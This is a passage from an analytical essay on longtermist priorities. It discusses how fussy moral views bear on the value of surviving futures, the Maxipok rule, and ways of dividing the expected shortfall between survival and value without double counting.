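Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view fussy if, on that view, a mostly-great future (one worth at least 0.5) is very unlikely unless people try harder than they do now to bring about the best outcomes. They suggest a probability below 1% as a rough threshold. They call a view easygoing if it counts a wide range of futures as mostly great. They conclude that nearly every plausible view is fussy, for reasons that depend on how value grows with resources.

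If value grows in proportion to resources, most futures are too small to come close to the best possible one. Civilisation could affect about 20 billion galaxies, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value. A society would also have to use its resources in nearly the best way. A few uses of matter and energy may produce far more value than the rest, so a society that chose slightly wrong could lose most of the total.

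An upper limit on value would not necessarily let a civilisation come close to the maximum without settling every galaxy. If the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, and the universe contains a vast number of alien civilisations, humanity can change the total only slightly. Over such a small change, the curve relating value to resources is almost straight, so the value humanity adds is again roughly proportional to the resources it uses.

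The limit could instead apply only to the difference that humanity makes. Forethought considers a version of this view that adds up goods and bads separately, treats them symmetrically, and puts common-sense utopia at least halfway to the limit. On this version, a civilisation settled around 10²² stars that devoted one part in 10²² of its resources to bads would contain a star system's worth of bads. That would be enough to cancel at least half of the maximum value, so even a tiny proportion of bads would prevent a mostly-great future.

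A view can still be easygoing if bads are subtracted from goods before the limit is applied, but this also has a strange result. A future with a million galaxies of misery and just enough flourishing elsewhere to balance it would be no better than extinction, yet adding one happy star system would make it nearly ideal.

That result counts against easygoing views, but proportional views have strange results too. They imply that a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Since every view has problems, how one averages over them matters a good deal. Moorhouse and MacAskill give an example with equal confidence in three views. Common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 on one view and 0.8 on the other two. The plain average is 0.53, which would make common-sense utopia mostly great.

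They reject that average because it treats the difference in value between extinction and the best feasible future as the same on every view. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe is over a billion times larger than people had thought. Under the plain average, that discovery should have cut the proportional view's weight to less than a billionth of what it was, which seems absurd. The methods they prefer give the proportional view more influence. They admit that comparing stakes across moral theories is very difficult and draw only tentative conclusions, so anyone who finds the plain average reasonable can accept most of their argument and still think that F is high.

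### Whether people would aim for it

A narrow target need not be hard to hit if people aim at it. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, but aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether future people would find out what is best and pursue it.

They doubt that most people would. If there are objective moral truths, they may be so alien that people avoid learning them, or learn them and don't care. If there are none, people who start with different preferences have little reason to end up with the same ones. Even two people who became classical utilitarians, and so cared only about happiness, would have to agree on which of an enormous range of possible experiences contained the most happiness. Advice from superintelligent AI could correct factual mistakes and poor reasoning, but it wouldn't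 remove differences in what people want.

Great wealth might make the future better, because people quickly run out of useful things to buy for themselves. An extremely rich person with even a weak wish to do good might therefore spend nearly everything on it. The evidence so far is discouraging, since billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of the $800 billion that their roughly $16 trillion would earn at a 5% return. Some selfish desires also have no limit, such as wanting to own more galaxies than a rival. And generous people might be mistaken about what is good and spend their money on, for example, temples to the wrong god.

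The two writers are more hopeful about trade. If most people want common-sense utopia in the Milky Way and a small group wants to fill the other galaxies with as much wellbeing as possible, both can get nearly everything they want. Trade works less well between groups whose values all grow in proportion to resources, since they want the same galaxies. Forethought guesses that if one person in 1,000 were altruistic, altruists would make up about one in 100 of the people with values of this kind. If those altruists all shared one view, controlled 1% of the distant resources and gained nothing from trade, the future would achieve about 1% of its possible value according to that view.

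Threats could undo the gains from trade. Someone who cared nothing for animals could threaten to mistreat vast numbers of them unless an animal lover handed over resources. If even a small share of threats were carried out, the harm could outweigh much of the good, especially on views that weigh bad things more heavily than good ones. Trade would also do little for the right values if a few people seized all the power and none of them held those values.

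In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill put the value of the future given survival at less than 1% of what it might be. He later raised this to nearly 10% because of arguments about convergence and trade, then lowered it to between 5% and 10% after closer analysis. The essay doesn't calculate this range from probabilities for each step, so it is his considered judgement. The roughly tenfold revision shows how sensitive that judgement is to arguments only a few years old.

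### Two clusters and Maxipok

A low average doesn't by itself show that people should work on F. An average of 0.1 could mean that every surviving future is worth 0.1, or that one in ten is worth nearly 1 and the rest are locked into near-worthlessness this century. In the second case, the nearly worthless futures would count as catastrophes under the SF cutoff, so MacAskill's illustrative S of 0.8 would fall to 0.08 and F would be close to 1. The only way to improve the future would then be to avoid a nearly worthless one, which is the aim of Bostrom's Maxipok rule.

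MacAskill and Assadi call the second picture Dichotomy in *Beyond Existential Risk*. In this picture, futures fall into one cluster near zero and another at some high value, with very little in between, and no action can move them outside the two clusters. Maxipok then follows if people can change the chance of catastrophe and differences within a cluster are very small. The second condition is demanding. If surviving futures had values around 0.9 and S was 0.8, making them all perfect would gain 0.08, which is too much to ignore even compared with the 0.18 gained by making survival certain.

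One argument for Dichotomy is that good civilisations may keep improving until they are nearly ideal. Bostrom suggested in 2013 that many sufficiently good civilisations would "asymptote to the optimal track". A civilisation worth 1% of the maximum might then eventually reach 90%. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator could learn what is valuable and not care, or refuse to learn it. But Bostrom could put most such dictatorships in the low cluster, since he counts any permanent and drastic loss of potential as an existential catastrophe. The example counts against his view only if some dictators would bring about middling futures. Some probably would, because a dictator might have partly good values or might spend half of an empire on good ends and half on monuments.

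Another argument is that value has an upper limit. If common-sense utopia is already close to that limit, most futures that avoid disaster will be too. MacAskill and Assadi grant that a limit is intuitively appealing, since hardly anyone would accept a 99.9% risk of extinction for a 0.1% chance of something better than common-sense utopia. But the limit has to be low enough that most futures come close to it and high enough that today's world doesn't. They also argue that badness has no limit, because a hell with ten times as many victims is plausibly ten times as bad. Terrible futures would then vary widely in value instead of clustering, and making one less terrible could do more good than preventing extinction.

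The remaining support is the claim that the best uses of resources are so good that everything else is close to worthless by comparison. In MacAskill and Assadi's precise version, the other likely uses with positive value must average less than a thousandth of the average value of the near-best uses. If so, a society that optimised for the best use would achieve a value in the high cluster, while any other society would achieve a value near zero.

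MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about whether the best possible experience could be a thousand times better than the best moments of people's lives, and the evidence is thin. In one survey, over half of the respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense, but twice is far less than a thousand times. MacAskill and Assadi also invite readers to choose between ten years as good as the best moments of their lives and three days of the best possible experience followed by a neutral life for the rest of the ten years. Three days is about a thousandth of ten years, so someone who prefers the long period doesn't believe that the best possible experience is a thousand times better. On the other hand, evolution never optimised humans for happiness, and other minds might have peaks that people can't imagine.

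MacAskill and Assadi's best general reply is that different groups may divide the resources of space between them. If people who want the best use control 30% of the galaxies, the future is worth about 0.30, even if everything else is worthless. A slightly larger share would make it slightly better, so values anywhere from 0 to 1 are possible. This reply doesn't require agreement about ethics, and it works even if good societies do become ideal, provided that some groups stay outside the basin. It depends on several groups surviving with their own territory, or on one ruler dividing the resources among different uses. It is also weaker if value has a low upper limit, because a small share of the galaxies could then be enough to reach it. In that case, they can answer only that the other groups might produce things of negative value.

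MacAskill and Assadi's weakest reply appeals to uncertainty. Averaging a two-cluster distribution with a spread-out one gives a spread-out distribution. But this average treats the stakes as equal, and they admit that the argument is too simple. If the best futures are far better when Dichotomy is true, those cases dominate the average and Maxipok applies again. They reply that anyone who lets high stakes count in this way will also have to consider views with ever higher stakes, until the expected value is no longer finite.

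That objection also weakens the case for a low F. One of the methods it applies to is the one that Moorhouse and MacAskill found more plausible than the plain average and used to give proportional views more weight than views with a limit. If extreme stakes are a reason to distrust that method, common-sense utopia could be worth about half of the best feasible future. Surviving futures might then be closer in value to each other and to 1, which is nearer to what a defender of Maxipok needs.

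Even without these considerations, someone who is 90% confident in Dichotomy should cut the expected benefit of improving surviving futures only by a factor of about ten, and a tenth of a large benefit can still compete with a small reduction in risk. All of this also assumes that improvements last.

### When survival could do harm

A small chance of the worst futures can be enough to make F negative, though the SF model assumes it is positive. In Forethought's example, the worst feasible future is worth −1 on two of the three moral views and −10,000 on the third, which limits how good a future can be but not how bad. The unweighted average of the three values is about −3,300. If all other surviving futures were worth 0.1 on average, a chance of about one in 33,000 of the worst future would make F negative.

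If there is no lower limit on how bad a future can be, an even smaller chance of a terrible future can make survival bad in expectation. There are about 10²² accessible star systems. If one happy star system is already close to the upper limit on value, a future that fills all of them with suffering would be more than 10²² times as bad as the best future is good. Survival would then be bad in expectation if the probability of that future were above one in 10²². *Beyond Existential Risk* treats this as a reason to doubt that a view with an upper limit can support Maxipok, because such a view might recommend extinction instead.

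MacAskill takes a milder position in *Better Futures* (2025). His draft work gives suffering and other bads about four to ten times as much weight as goods. Suppose the worst feasible future would be worth −1 if bads and goods had equal weight, and the other futures average 0.1. F then turns negative if the probability of the worst future exceeds about 2.4% at the lower weight, or 1% at the higher one. He expects people to create bads less often than they miss chances to create goods, and he currently suspects that capturing the upside deserves priority over reducing s-risks, though he is far from certain. Someone who expects powerful groups to often carry out threats against each other could reasonably disagree.

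If F is negative, raising S is harmful only if the average value given catastrophe is higher than F. Suppose F is −0.05. If a catastrophe leaves nothing, raising S by one percentage point lowers expected value by 0.0005. But if catastrophes include AI takeovers full of suffering, and their average value is −0.20, the same change raises expected value by 0.0015. F also depends on aliens, because it measures the difference we make. If aliens would otherwise settle our region and were more likely than us to fill it with suffering, our presence would prevent some of that suffering and so raise F. These calculations don't settle what anyone may do, since a person can think survival is bad in expectation and still think it wrong to let people die.

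### When the average might not exist

F could also fail to be any number at all. Wilkinson imagines civilisation spreading until the expansion of space has cut its settlements off from one another. Each settlement has some chance of dying out in a given period and at least as great a chance of founding another. No single disaster can reach them all, so the total number of years that settlements last can become enormous. He assumes at first that an average year is equally likely to be good or bad. He then replaces the resulting distribution with a simpler one that behaves in the same way:

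p(v) = a / (b + |v|√|v|)

Here p(v) is the probability density of a future with value v, and a and b are positive constants. The expected value is the sum of every v multiplied by its density. For large v the density falls in proportion to 1/(v√v), so the product falls only in proportion to 1/√v. The sum over good futures with values up to V therefore grows roughly with √V. Including futures a hundred times more valuable makes the sum about ten times larger, and it grows without limit. The sum over bad futures is negative infinity, so the expected value is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. It is still undefined if good futures are somewhat more likely than bad ones, because both sums are still infinite.

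The scale for F is still defined in this case, because a distribution has percentiles even when it has no average. The Cauchy distribution, for example, has no average, but its 99.99th percentile is about 3,183 if a quarter of futures lie above 1 and a quarter below −1. The best feasible future would have a definite value but the average future would not, so F and the product S × F would be undefined.

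One reply is that physics limits how much value there can be. *Beyond Existential Risk* notes that current theories seem to allow only a finite number of arrangements of matter and energy in the accessible universe. If value is bounded in both directions, the average exists, however large the bounds are. Wilkinson answers that we probably don't know that endless growth is impossible. Some cosmologists take seriously the idea of creating new universes, for example, and giving his distribution any probability above zero leaves the overall average undefined, even if the rest of the probability goes to a better-behaved distribution. The dispute is therefore about whether a rational person must give some probability to everything that nobody has ruled out. Someone who ignores sufficiently improbable futures gets a finite F, but it can depend heavily on the cutoff they choose.

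Another option is to give up risk neutrality. The sums can become finite if each extra unit of value counts for less as a good future gets better, and each extra unit of disvalue counts for less as a bad one gets worse. For Wilkinson's distribution, taking the square root of value doesn't shrink the extremes quite enough, but taking the cube root does. Giving up risk neutrality would change F even in ordinary cases. On a cube-root scale, a future worth 0.001 of the best feasible one counts as 0.1, and a future worth 0.1 counts as 0.46. This would remove much of the gap between an ordinary good future and the best one, and so much of the case for a low F.

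Wilkinson prefers to keep risk neutrality and extend the theory of expected value. One existing extension, Relative Expectation Theory, compares two options' outcomes at each percentile, such as median against median, and averages the differences. This gives sensible answers when an action raises the value of surviving futures (F) without changing the chance of survival (S), but no answer when an action changes S. Wilkinson considers that unacceptable in a theory for real decisions.

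He proposes a stronger extension, Invariant Value Theory, to fill the gap. By his criteria, a satisfactory theory should count a lower risk of extinction as an improvement if the distribution leans towards good futures, a loss if it leans towards bad ones, and neither if it is perfectly balanced. Whether raising S helps would then still depend on which way surviving futures lean, even if F had no definite value.

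## Dividing the loss so that nothing is counted twice

Suppose a project raises the chance of survival from 0.80 to 0.81, and surviving futures are worth 0.1 on average with or without the project. The expected value of the future rises from 0.080 to 0.081, so the project is worth 0.001. Someone writing a funding proposal could easily double this by listing 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 as a loss averted, because a catastrophe is now less likely, and another 0.001 as a gain, because a good future is now more likely. Each entry is correct on its own, but adding them counts the same benefit twice, because both describe the same percentage point of probability moving from catastrophe to survival.

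The same mistake can also make a prospect look worse than it is. If the risk of catastrophe is 20% and surviving is worth 0.1, the prospect is worth 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. Subtracting 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 for the future that a catastrophe would destroy gives 0.06, which counts the loss twice, because the 0.08 already excludes that future. The correct value can be reached by starting from extinction and adding 0.08 to 0, or by starting from certain survival and subtracting 0.02 from 0.10. The error comes from starting at extinction and still subtracting the 0.02.

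Two entries are correct if a catastrophe would leave something worse than nothing, say a future worth −0.05. The project then removes 0.0005 of expected harm and adds 0.001 of expected good. These don't overlap, because the harm is measured from −0.05 to zero and the good from zero to 0.1.

### The whole shortfall

Double counting is harder to spot when the question is how much of the best feasible future we should expect to lose, and why. With S at 0.8 and F at 0.1, the future is worth 0.08, so it falls short of a certain best feasible future by 0.92. That shortfall has three parts:

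1 − SF = (1 − S)F + S(1 − F) + (1 − S)(1 − F)

0.92 = 0.02 + 0.72 + 0.18

The first two parts are the strip and the block from the drawing of the square, which are the gains from perfecting survival alone and value alone, respectively. The 0.18 in the corner is the interaction term, the part of the loss that exists only because both factors are below 1. It is the 20% chance of catastrophe multiplied by the 0.9 by which the future would probably have fallen short even without a catastrophe.

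Suppose two people each write a report on one of the problems. The first says that a catastrophe would lose us the best feasible future and has a 20% chance of happening, so the loss from catastrophe is 0.20. The second says that a typical surviving future misses 90% of what it could achieve, so the loss from low value is 0.90. These add up to 1.10, which can't be right, since a prospect with a positive value can't fall short of 1 by more than 1. The true shortfall is 0.92, and the excess is the 0.18 interaction term, which both people have included. The error is harder to notice when the total is below 1. With S at 0.95 and F at 0.5, the same method gives 0.05 + 0.50 = 0.55, which looks reasonable, but the true shortfall is 0.525.

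The first person's reasoning is understandable, because people often describe an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's potential. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves 2024) discusses whether to define such a catastrophe by the loss of expected value or by the loss of potential. If potential means the best feasible future, a catastrophe destroys potential worth 1 but an expected value of only 0.1. Either measure can be useful. But the loss of potential already includes the amount by which ordinary surviving futures fall short of the best one, so anyone who uses that measure can't count the shortfall again separately.

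A division of the loss can also leave some of it out. MacAskill's gains of 2% and 72% are right for comparing the two problems, each solved alone, but they add up to only 74%, while solving both would gain 92%.

The size of the interaction term varies a good deal. This table uses the running example and three other pairs of values that Forethought treats as reasonable:

| S | F | Certain survival alone | Ideal value alone | Interaction | Total shortfall |
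|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.175 | 0.325 | 0.175 | 0.675 |
| 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.92 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.0475 | 0.9525 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 0.0099 | 0.9901 |

In the last row, the interaction is only 1% of the shortfall, but it is 99 times the gain from making survival certain alone. How we assign it can therefore change the apparent importance of survival a hundredfold, while hardly affecting that of improving surviving futures.

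### Changing one factor at a time

Economists and sociologists have the same problem whenever two causes change an outcome together. *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think* (Naszodi, 2021) describes ways to divide the change between them. One can change the two factors in sequence, in either order, and credit each with the difference it makes at its turn. One can also change each factor separately from the same starting point and report the remainder as a joint effect.

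If we raise survival first, increasing S from 0.8 to 1 while F is still 0.1 gains 0.02, and then increasing F from 0.1 to 1 gains 0.90. If we raise value first, increasing F to 1 while S is still 0.8 gains 0.72, and then increasing S to 1 gains 0.20. The total is 0.92 in both orders, but each order credits the whole interaction term to the factor raised last.

Naszodi thinks the joint effect should stay separate, for two reasons she takes from earlier work by Biewen. Keeping it separate means that the result doesn't depend on an assumed order of changes, and that no factor gets sole credit for something that needed both. Her example is instant coffee, which requires both powder and water. Changing one factor at a time credits all the pleasure of the coffee to whichever ingredient is added last.

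The choice can matter in practice. She studied the share of couples in which both partners had the same level of education, and asked how much of the change came from people's preferences and how much from the education levels of the available partners. In Romania between 1977 and 2011, changing preferences alone had a substantial negative effect, but the joint effect was positive and about as large, so the effect of preferences nearly disappears if one adds the joint effect to it. The choice made little difference in her American and Portuguese data.

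Some researchers routinely report the joint effect separately. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), for example, divides the change in jobs' exposure to AI into a part from reallocation, a part from redesign and an interaction between them. Reporting it separately seems the most honest way to describe the shortfall of the future, since the reader sees all three numbers.

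It is less helpful to someone deciding what to work on, because the benefit of fixing one factor depends on what happens to the other. For that person, counting the factors in a particular order can be right. A funder who can only affect survival, and who expects F to stay at 0.1, should value making survival certain at 0.02. A funder who is confident that any surviving civilisation will become nearly ideal should use a figure close to 0.20. Work on F is likewise worth 0.72 if the risk of catastrophe stays at 20% and 0.90 if somebody else removes that risk.

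This also explains both wrong totals. Adding 0.20 and 0.90 treats each factor as if it went last, and adding 0.02 and 0.72 treats each as if it went first.

For small changes, the order hardly matters. Raising S and F by one percentage point each takes the total from 0.08 to 0.81 × 0.11 = 0.0891, a gain of 0.0091. Of that, 0.001 comes from S alone, 0.008 from F alone and only 0.0001 from the interaction. Disputes over the interaction term are therefore mainly about how to describe huge changes, such as eliminating existential risk, and have little bearing on most projects anyone could fund.

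### Dividing the interaction equally

The Shapley value is a rule from game theory for dividing what a group earns among its members. Each member gets the average of what they would add over every order in which the group could form. With two factors there are only two orders, so the rule splits the interaction term equally between them. Survival gets the average of 0.02 and 0.20, which is 0.11, and value gets the average of 0.72 and 0.90, which is 0.81.

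*Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) uses a shortcut for a product of two factors. Each factor's share is its change multiplied by the average of the other factor's old and new values. S changes by 0.2 and the average of F's two values, 0.1 and 1, is 0.55, so survival gets 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.11. F changes by 0.9 and the average of S's two values, 0.8 and 1, is 0.9, so value gets 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

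Equal division is useful when there is no reason to put either factor first and people want a single number for each, such as when two organisations must share credit for joint work. It is a weaker guide to decisions, because making survival certain would be worth exactly 0.11 only if surviving futures were worth 0.55 on average, which nobody in the example believes.

The result also depends on how many factors there are. Suppose F is itself the product of two factors, say 0.2 for how well a civilisation uses space and 0.5 for how well it treats digital minds. S, F and the total haven't changed. But the Shapley value now averages over six orders:

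(0.02 + 0.02 + 0.10 + 0.04 + 0.20 + 0.20) / 6 ≈ 0.097

Survival's share has fallen from 0.11 to 0.097 because someone described surviving futures in more detail. F could plausibly have any number of factors, and it's hard to see why survival's share should depend on how many an author names.

A more serious problem arises when a factor appears to help under one order and harm under the other. *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues, 2026) examines how often this happens in the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition. This standard method divides the difference between two groups' average outcomes into a part due to the groups' characteristics and a part due to how those characteristics lead to outcomes. The analyst has to choose one group as the reference, which has the same effect as choosing an order.

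They compared the death rates of men and women in intensive care across 139 subsets of patients. In one subset, people with moderately high heart rates, the death rate was 3.5 percentage points higher for men. With women as the reference, differences in the patients' condition on admission added 2.1 points to that gap. With men as the reference, the same differences reduced it by 0.7 points, though this second figure was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The total gap was the same either way. With ordinary linear regression, at least one component changed sign in 27 of the 139 subsets, but the reversal was significant at the 5% level in only 2 of them. With a pretrained transformer, a more complex statistical model, at least one component changed sign in 76 subsets, and the reversal was significant in 19. Most reversals were therefore not statistically significant, but significant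 ones still occurred with the better model.

In the product of S and F, survival's share can change sign only if F does, a possibility some people take seriously. If surviving futures are worth −0.05 on average, making survival certain without improving them loses 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01. Making survival certain after somebody has made them ideal gains 0.20. The Shapley value averages these to +0.095, which makes certain survival look clearly good even though it would do harm unless somebody first improved the surviving futures. Quintero and colleagues similarly object to averaging components with opposite signs and advise analysts to report both directions. That seems right here too, at least for anyone who isn't sure that F is positive.

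### Logarithms

Another way to deal with the interaction is to choose a scale on which there isn't one. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so

ln(SF) = ln S + ln F

In the running example, ln 0.8 is about −0.22 and ln 0.1 is about −2.30. Their sum is ln 0.08, or about −2.53. On this scale, survival accounts for about 9% of the shortfall and value for about 91%, whichever is counted first. Without logarithms, S has to grow by a factor of 1.25 and F by a factor of 10 to reach the ideal, which is 1.25 × 10 = 12.5 times as large as 0.08.

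| Method | Due to survival | Due to value | Interaction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction kept separate | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.92 |
| Survival first | 0.02 | 0.90 | | 0.92 |
| Value first | 0.20 | 0.72 | | 0.92 |
| Equal division | 0.11 | 0.81 | | 0.92 |
| Logarithms (log units) | 0.22 | 2.30 | | 2.53 |

Logarithms are useful for thinking about proportional changes. Raising either S or F by a tenth, from 0.8 to 0.88 or from 0.1 to 0.11, brings the total to 0.088. Logarithms also work well with many factors, because survival's logarithmic loss, −ln 0.8, stays at 0.22 when F is split into 0.2 × 0.5.

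Logarithms do not measure expected value. Going from 0.08 to 0.16 is the same step on a logarithmic scale as going from 0.4 to 0.8, because both double the total, but the first adds 0.08 and the second adds 0.40. Averaging logarithms can also rank gambles differently from expected value. A coin toss between a future worth 0.2 and one worth 0.01 has an expected value of 0.105, which is better than a guaranteed 0.08. If we average the logarithms instead, the toss is only as good as a guaranteed 0.045, which is worse than 0.08. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so anyone maximising the average logarithm would reject any option with some chance of a worthless future whenever another option had none. Negative values of F have no real logarithm.

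Multiplying the total of 0.92 by the logarithmic shares converts them back into ordinary value, about 0.08 for survival and 0.84 for value. This is a legitimate attribution, but it is one more convention. The methods give different shares because each follows a different route from the point where S is 0.8 and F is 0.1 to the point where both are 1. Every route gains the same 0.92. The survival-first and value-first methods each raise one factor all the way to 1 before changing the other. Equal division follows the straight line between the two points. The rescaled logarithms follow a curve on which each factor grows at a steady percentage rate.

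### Dividing the effect of an action

Most decisions are about a particular action rather than the whole shortfall. *Beyond Existential Risk* contains a formula for splitting an action's effect. Call the action x, and compare it with a baseline, b, in which someone wastes the time or money they could have spent. P_x is the probability that no existential catastrophe happens if they take the action, and P_b is the same probability in the baseline. K_x is the expected value of the future given the action and no catastrophe, and K_b is the same for the baseline. ΔEV_x is the amount by which the action raises expected value. Then

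ΔEV_x = (P_x − P_b)K_b + P_x(K_x − K_b)

The first term, (P_x − P_b)K_b, is the existential impact, and the second, P_x(K_x − K_b), is the trajectory impact.

The formula assumes that the future is worth nothing after a catastrophe, whatever anyone does. The expected value is then P_xK_x with the action and P_bK_b without it. Subtracting the second from the first, then adding and subtracting P_xK_b, gives the two terms.

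To find the interaction, we can split the trajectory impact further:

P_x(K_x − K_b) = P_b(K_x − K_b) + (P_x − P_b)(K_x − K_b)

The last product is the interaction, so the formula puts all of it in the trajectory impact, which is the survival-first method. The value-first version would be (P_x − P_b)K_x + P_b(K_x − K_b), with the interaction in the existential impact.

Suppose a treaty would raise the chance of survival from 0.8 to 0.9 and the value of surviving futures from 0.1 to 0.2. The total would rise from 0.08 to 0.18, a gain of 0.10. The published formula counts the change in survival first, so the existential impact is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 and the trajectory impact is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Counting the change in value first gives the same total gain but doubles the existential impact to 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 and lowers the trajectory impact to 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08.

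The order of counting can matter for the argument about Maxipok, the rule of maximising the chance of survival. *Beyond Existential Risk* tests a version on which any action that is near-best overall in the highest-stakes decisions must also be close to near-best in existential impact. As an illustration, the paper suggests 90% of the maximum for near-best and 88% for close to near-best. Suppose the only alternative to the treaty is a safety project that raises the chance of survival to 0.92 and leaves the value of surviving futures at 0.1. The treaty is far better overall, with a gain of 0.10 against the project's 0.012. If survival is counted first, the treaty's existential impact is 0.01 against the project's 0.012. That is 83% of the maximum, below the 88% threshold, so this version of Maxipok fails. If value is counted first, the treaty's existential impact is 0.02 against the project's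 0.012, and Maxipok passes.

The survival-first definition is the right one for testing Maxipok, which tells people to rank actions by the chance of survival they give. K_b is the same for every option, so ranking by (P_x − P_b)K_b gives the same order as long as K_b is positive. Someone who followed Maxipok would choose the safety project, because 0.92 is higher than 0.90, and would give up 0.088 of expected value. Under the value-first definition, an action could score well on existential impact just by improving surviving futures, so the test would no longer be about Maxipok.

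The formula does leave something out if futures after a catastrophe have value. Let W_x and W_b be their expected value with the action and in the baseline. The full difference then has three terms:

ΔEV_x = (P_x − P_b)(K_b − W_b) + P_x(K_x − K_b) + (1 − P_x)(W_x − W_b)

The last term covers work such as making AI-controlled futures better in case humans lose control, which would otherwise have neither an existential nor a trajectory impact. Suppose a programme raises the chance of survival from 0.80 to 0.81, the value of surviving futures from 0.10 to 0.11, and the value of futures after a catastrophe from 0.015 to 0.020. The three terms are 0.00085, 0.0081 and 0.00095, for a total of 0.0099. This matches the difference between the full value of the prospect with the programme, 0.0929, and without it, 0.0830.

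### The strong world government

The strong world government in *Beyond Existential Risk* would remove a 1% risk of extinction but make the future 5% less valuable. If K is the value of a surviving future without the world government, then P_b is 0.99, P_x is 1, K_b is K and K_x is 0.95K.

The existential impact is (1 − 0.99) × K = +0.01K. The trajectory impact is 1 × (0.95K − K) = −0.05K. The two add up to −0.04K, which equals the direct difference, 0.95K − 0.99K.

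The other order counts the loss of value first, while the chance of survival is still 0.99, so the loss is 0.99 × 0.05K = 0.0495K. Removing the 1% risk then saves a future worth 0.95K, which gains 0.01 × 0.95K = 0.0095K. The total is again +0.0095K − 0.0495K = −0.04K. The interaction is −0.0005K, which is the 5% loss of value in the 1% of cases where there is a future only because of the world government. Counting survival first adds this amount to the harm, whereas counting value first subtracts it from the benefit.

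Whether the world government is a good idea depends on the two percentages, not on the order. Since it makes survival certain, it is worth having only if the percentage of future value lost is smaller than the risk it removes. At a 1% risk, any loss above 1% is too much. If the risk were 10%, the world government would have an existential impact of +0.10K and a trajectory impact of −0.05K, and would be well worth having. Other dangers don't change which option is better if they are independent and the world government doesn't affect them. If they left only an 80% chance of survival, both prospects would shrink by a fifth and the difference would be −0.032K.

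So the case shows that Maxipok can give the wrong answer, but not how often it does. One reader made this complaint in reply to MacAskill and Assadi, pointing out that Bostrom called Maxipok at best a rule of thumb. On this view, we should judge it by how often it leads to good choices compared with other rules people could follow. The same reader suspected that most things that could be locked in and would predictably move us away from the best outcomes would leave futures less than 10% as good as they would otherwise have been. If so, most of these lock-ins would themselves be existential catastrophes, and a lasting loss of just 5% would be unusual. The example can't show whether this is right, because it takes the 5% as given.

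### When several projects claim the same future

Even if everyone splits the effect of their own action correctly, the results might not add up across projects. Suppose one organisation could raise S from 0.8 to 0.9, and another could raise F from 0.1 to 0.2. Alone, the first would raise S × F by 0.01 and the second by 0.08. Together they would raise it by 0.10, which is 0.01 more than the sum of their separate effects. If each instead reports what it added given that the other succeeded, the first claims 0.02 and the second 0.09. Each organisation can defend its own figure, but the sum, 0.11, overstates what the two achieved together.

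The gap can be larger when two projects would prevent the same catastrophe. Suppose either one would raise S from 0.8 to 0.9, and doing both would add nothing more. Each project alone would gain 0.01 over a baseline in which nobody acts, but both together would also gain only 0.01. If both go ahead, removing either one would change nothing, since the other would be enough. Dividing the gain equally credits each with 0.005. That may be fair, but someone deciding whether to fund the second project after the first is secure should value it at zero.

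### A test for any estimate

In each of these errors, the parts of the estimate don't add up to the difference in expected value between the two prospects. We can find that difference by describing both prospects completely, calculating the expected value of each, and subtracting one from the other.

A complete description includes the chance of survival (S), the value of surviving futures (F) and the value of futures after a catastrophe, all under the same definition of catastrophe. It also includes what everyone else is doing, because a project's effect depends on whether others have already improved S or F. The same list applies to estimates in other units, such as years of life for people alive today.

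*Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* plots the value of humanity at each moment as a curve over time. The value of the whole future is the area under the curve, and the value of changing the future is the area between the old curve and the new one. One can divide that area into pieces labeled survival, progress or better values, but the pieces have to cover all of it without overlapping.

People who explain the output of machine learning models use the same check. *Shapley Values* describes a model that gave one penguin a 21% probability of being female, when the average for the dataset was 51%. The contributions of bill length and the penguin's other features must add up to that difference of about 30 percentage points. If they added up to 40, something would be wrong, however the total was divided among the features.

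The test detects when someone has measured one part against a different world from the others. Passing it doesn't show that the inputs are right, or that one way of dividing the interaction is better than another, since every row in the table that adds up to 0.92 passes.

Supporters of a programme might claim that it gains 0.02 of the value of the best feasible future, with 0.01 from reducing existential risk by one percentage point and 0.01 from making surviving futures one point better. This total values the extra chance of survival as if the future would be ideal, and the improvement as if survival were certain. If the chance of survival (S) starts at 0.80, the value of surviving futures (F) starts at 0.10, and catastrophes leave nothing of value, the programme raises expected value from 0.0800 to 0.0891. That is a gain of 0.0091, or 91 basis points of future value, which is less than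 half of the claim. If the change in survival is counted first, it contributes 0.0010 and the improvement in value contributes 0.0081. If the improvement in value is counted first, survival contributes 0.0011 and value 0.0080.

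## Basis points of future value as a common unit

The programme that raised the chance of survival and the value of surviving futures by one percentage point each gained 91 basis points of the value of the best feasible future. Counting only the lower risk of catastrophe would give 100 basis points, and dividing the gain by the 0.08 that the future was already worth would give about 1,140. All three figures are correct, because a basis point is one ten-thousandth of a quantity and each figure uses a different quantity.

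### Three units with one name

A basis point of existential risk is a change of 0.01 percentage points in the probability of existential catastrophe, such as a fall from 20% to 19.99%. It measures probability alone, so two people can agree that a project averts one basis point of risk and still disagree about how much good that does.

A basis point of the best feasible future is a gain of 0.0001 in expected value. A basis point of current expected value is a gain of one ten-thousandth of that value. If S is 0.8 and F is 0.1, current expected value is 0.08, so a basis point of it is 0.000008.

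To convert between them, we work out how much S × F changes. Cutting the risk of catastrophe by one basis point raises S by 0.0001, so the total rises by

0.0001 × 0.1 = 0.00001

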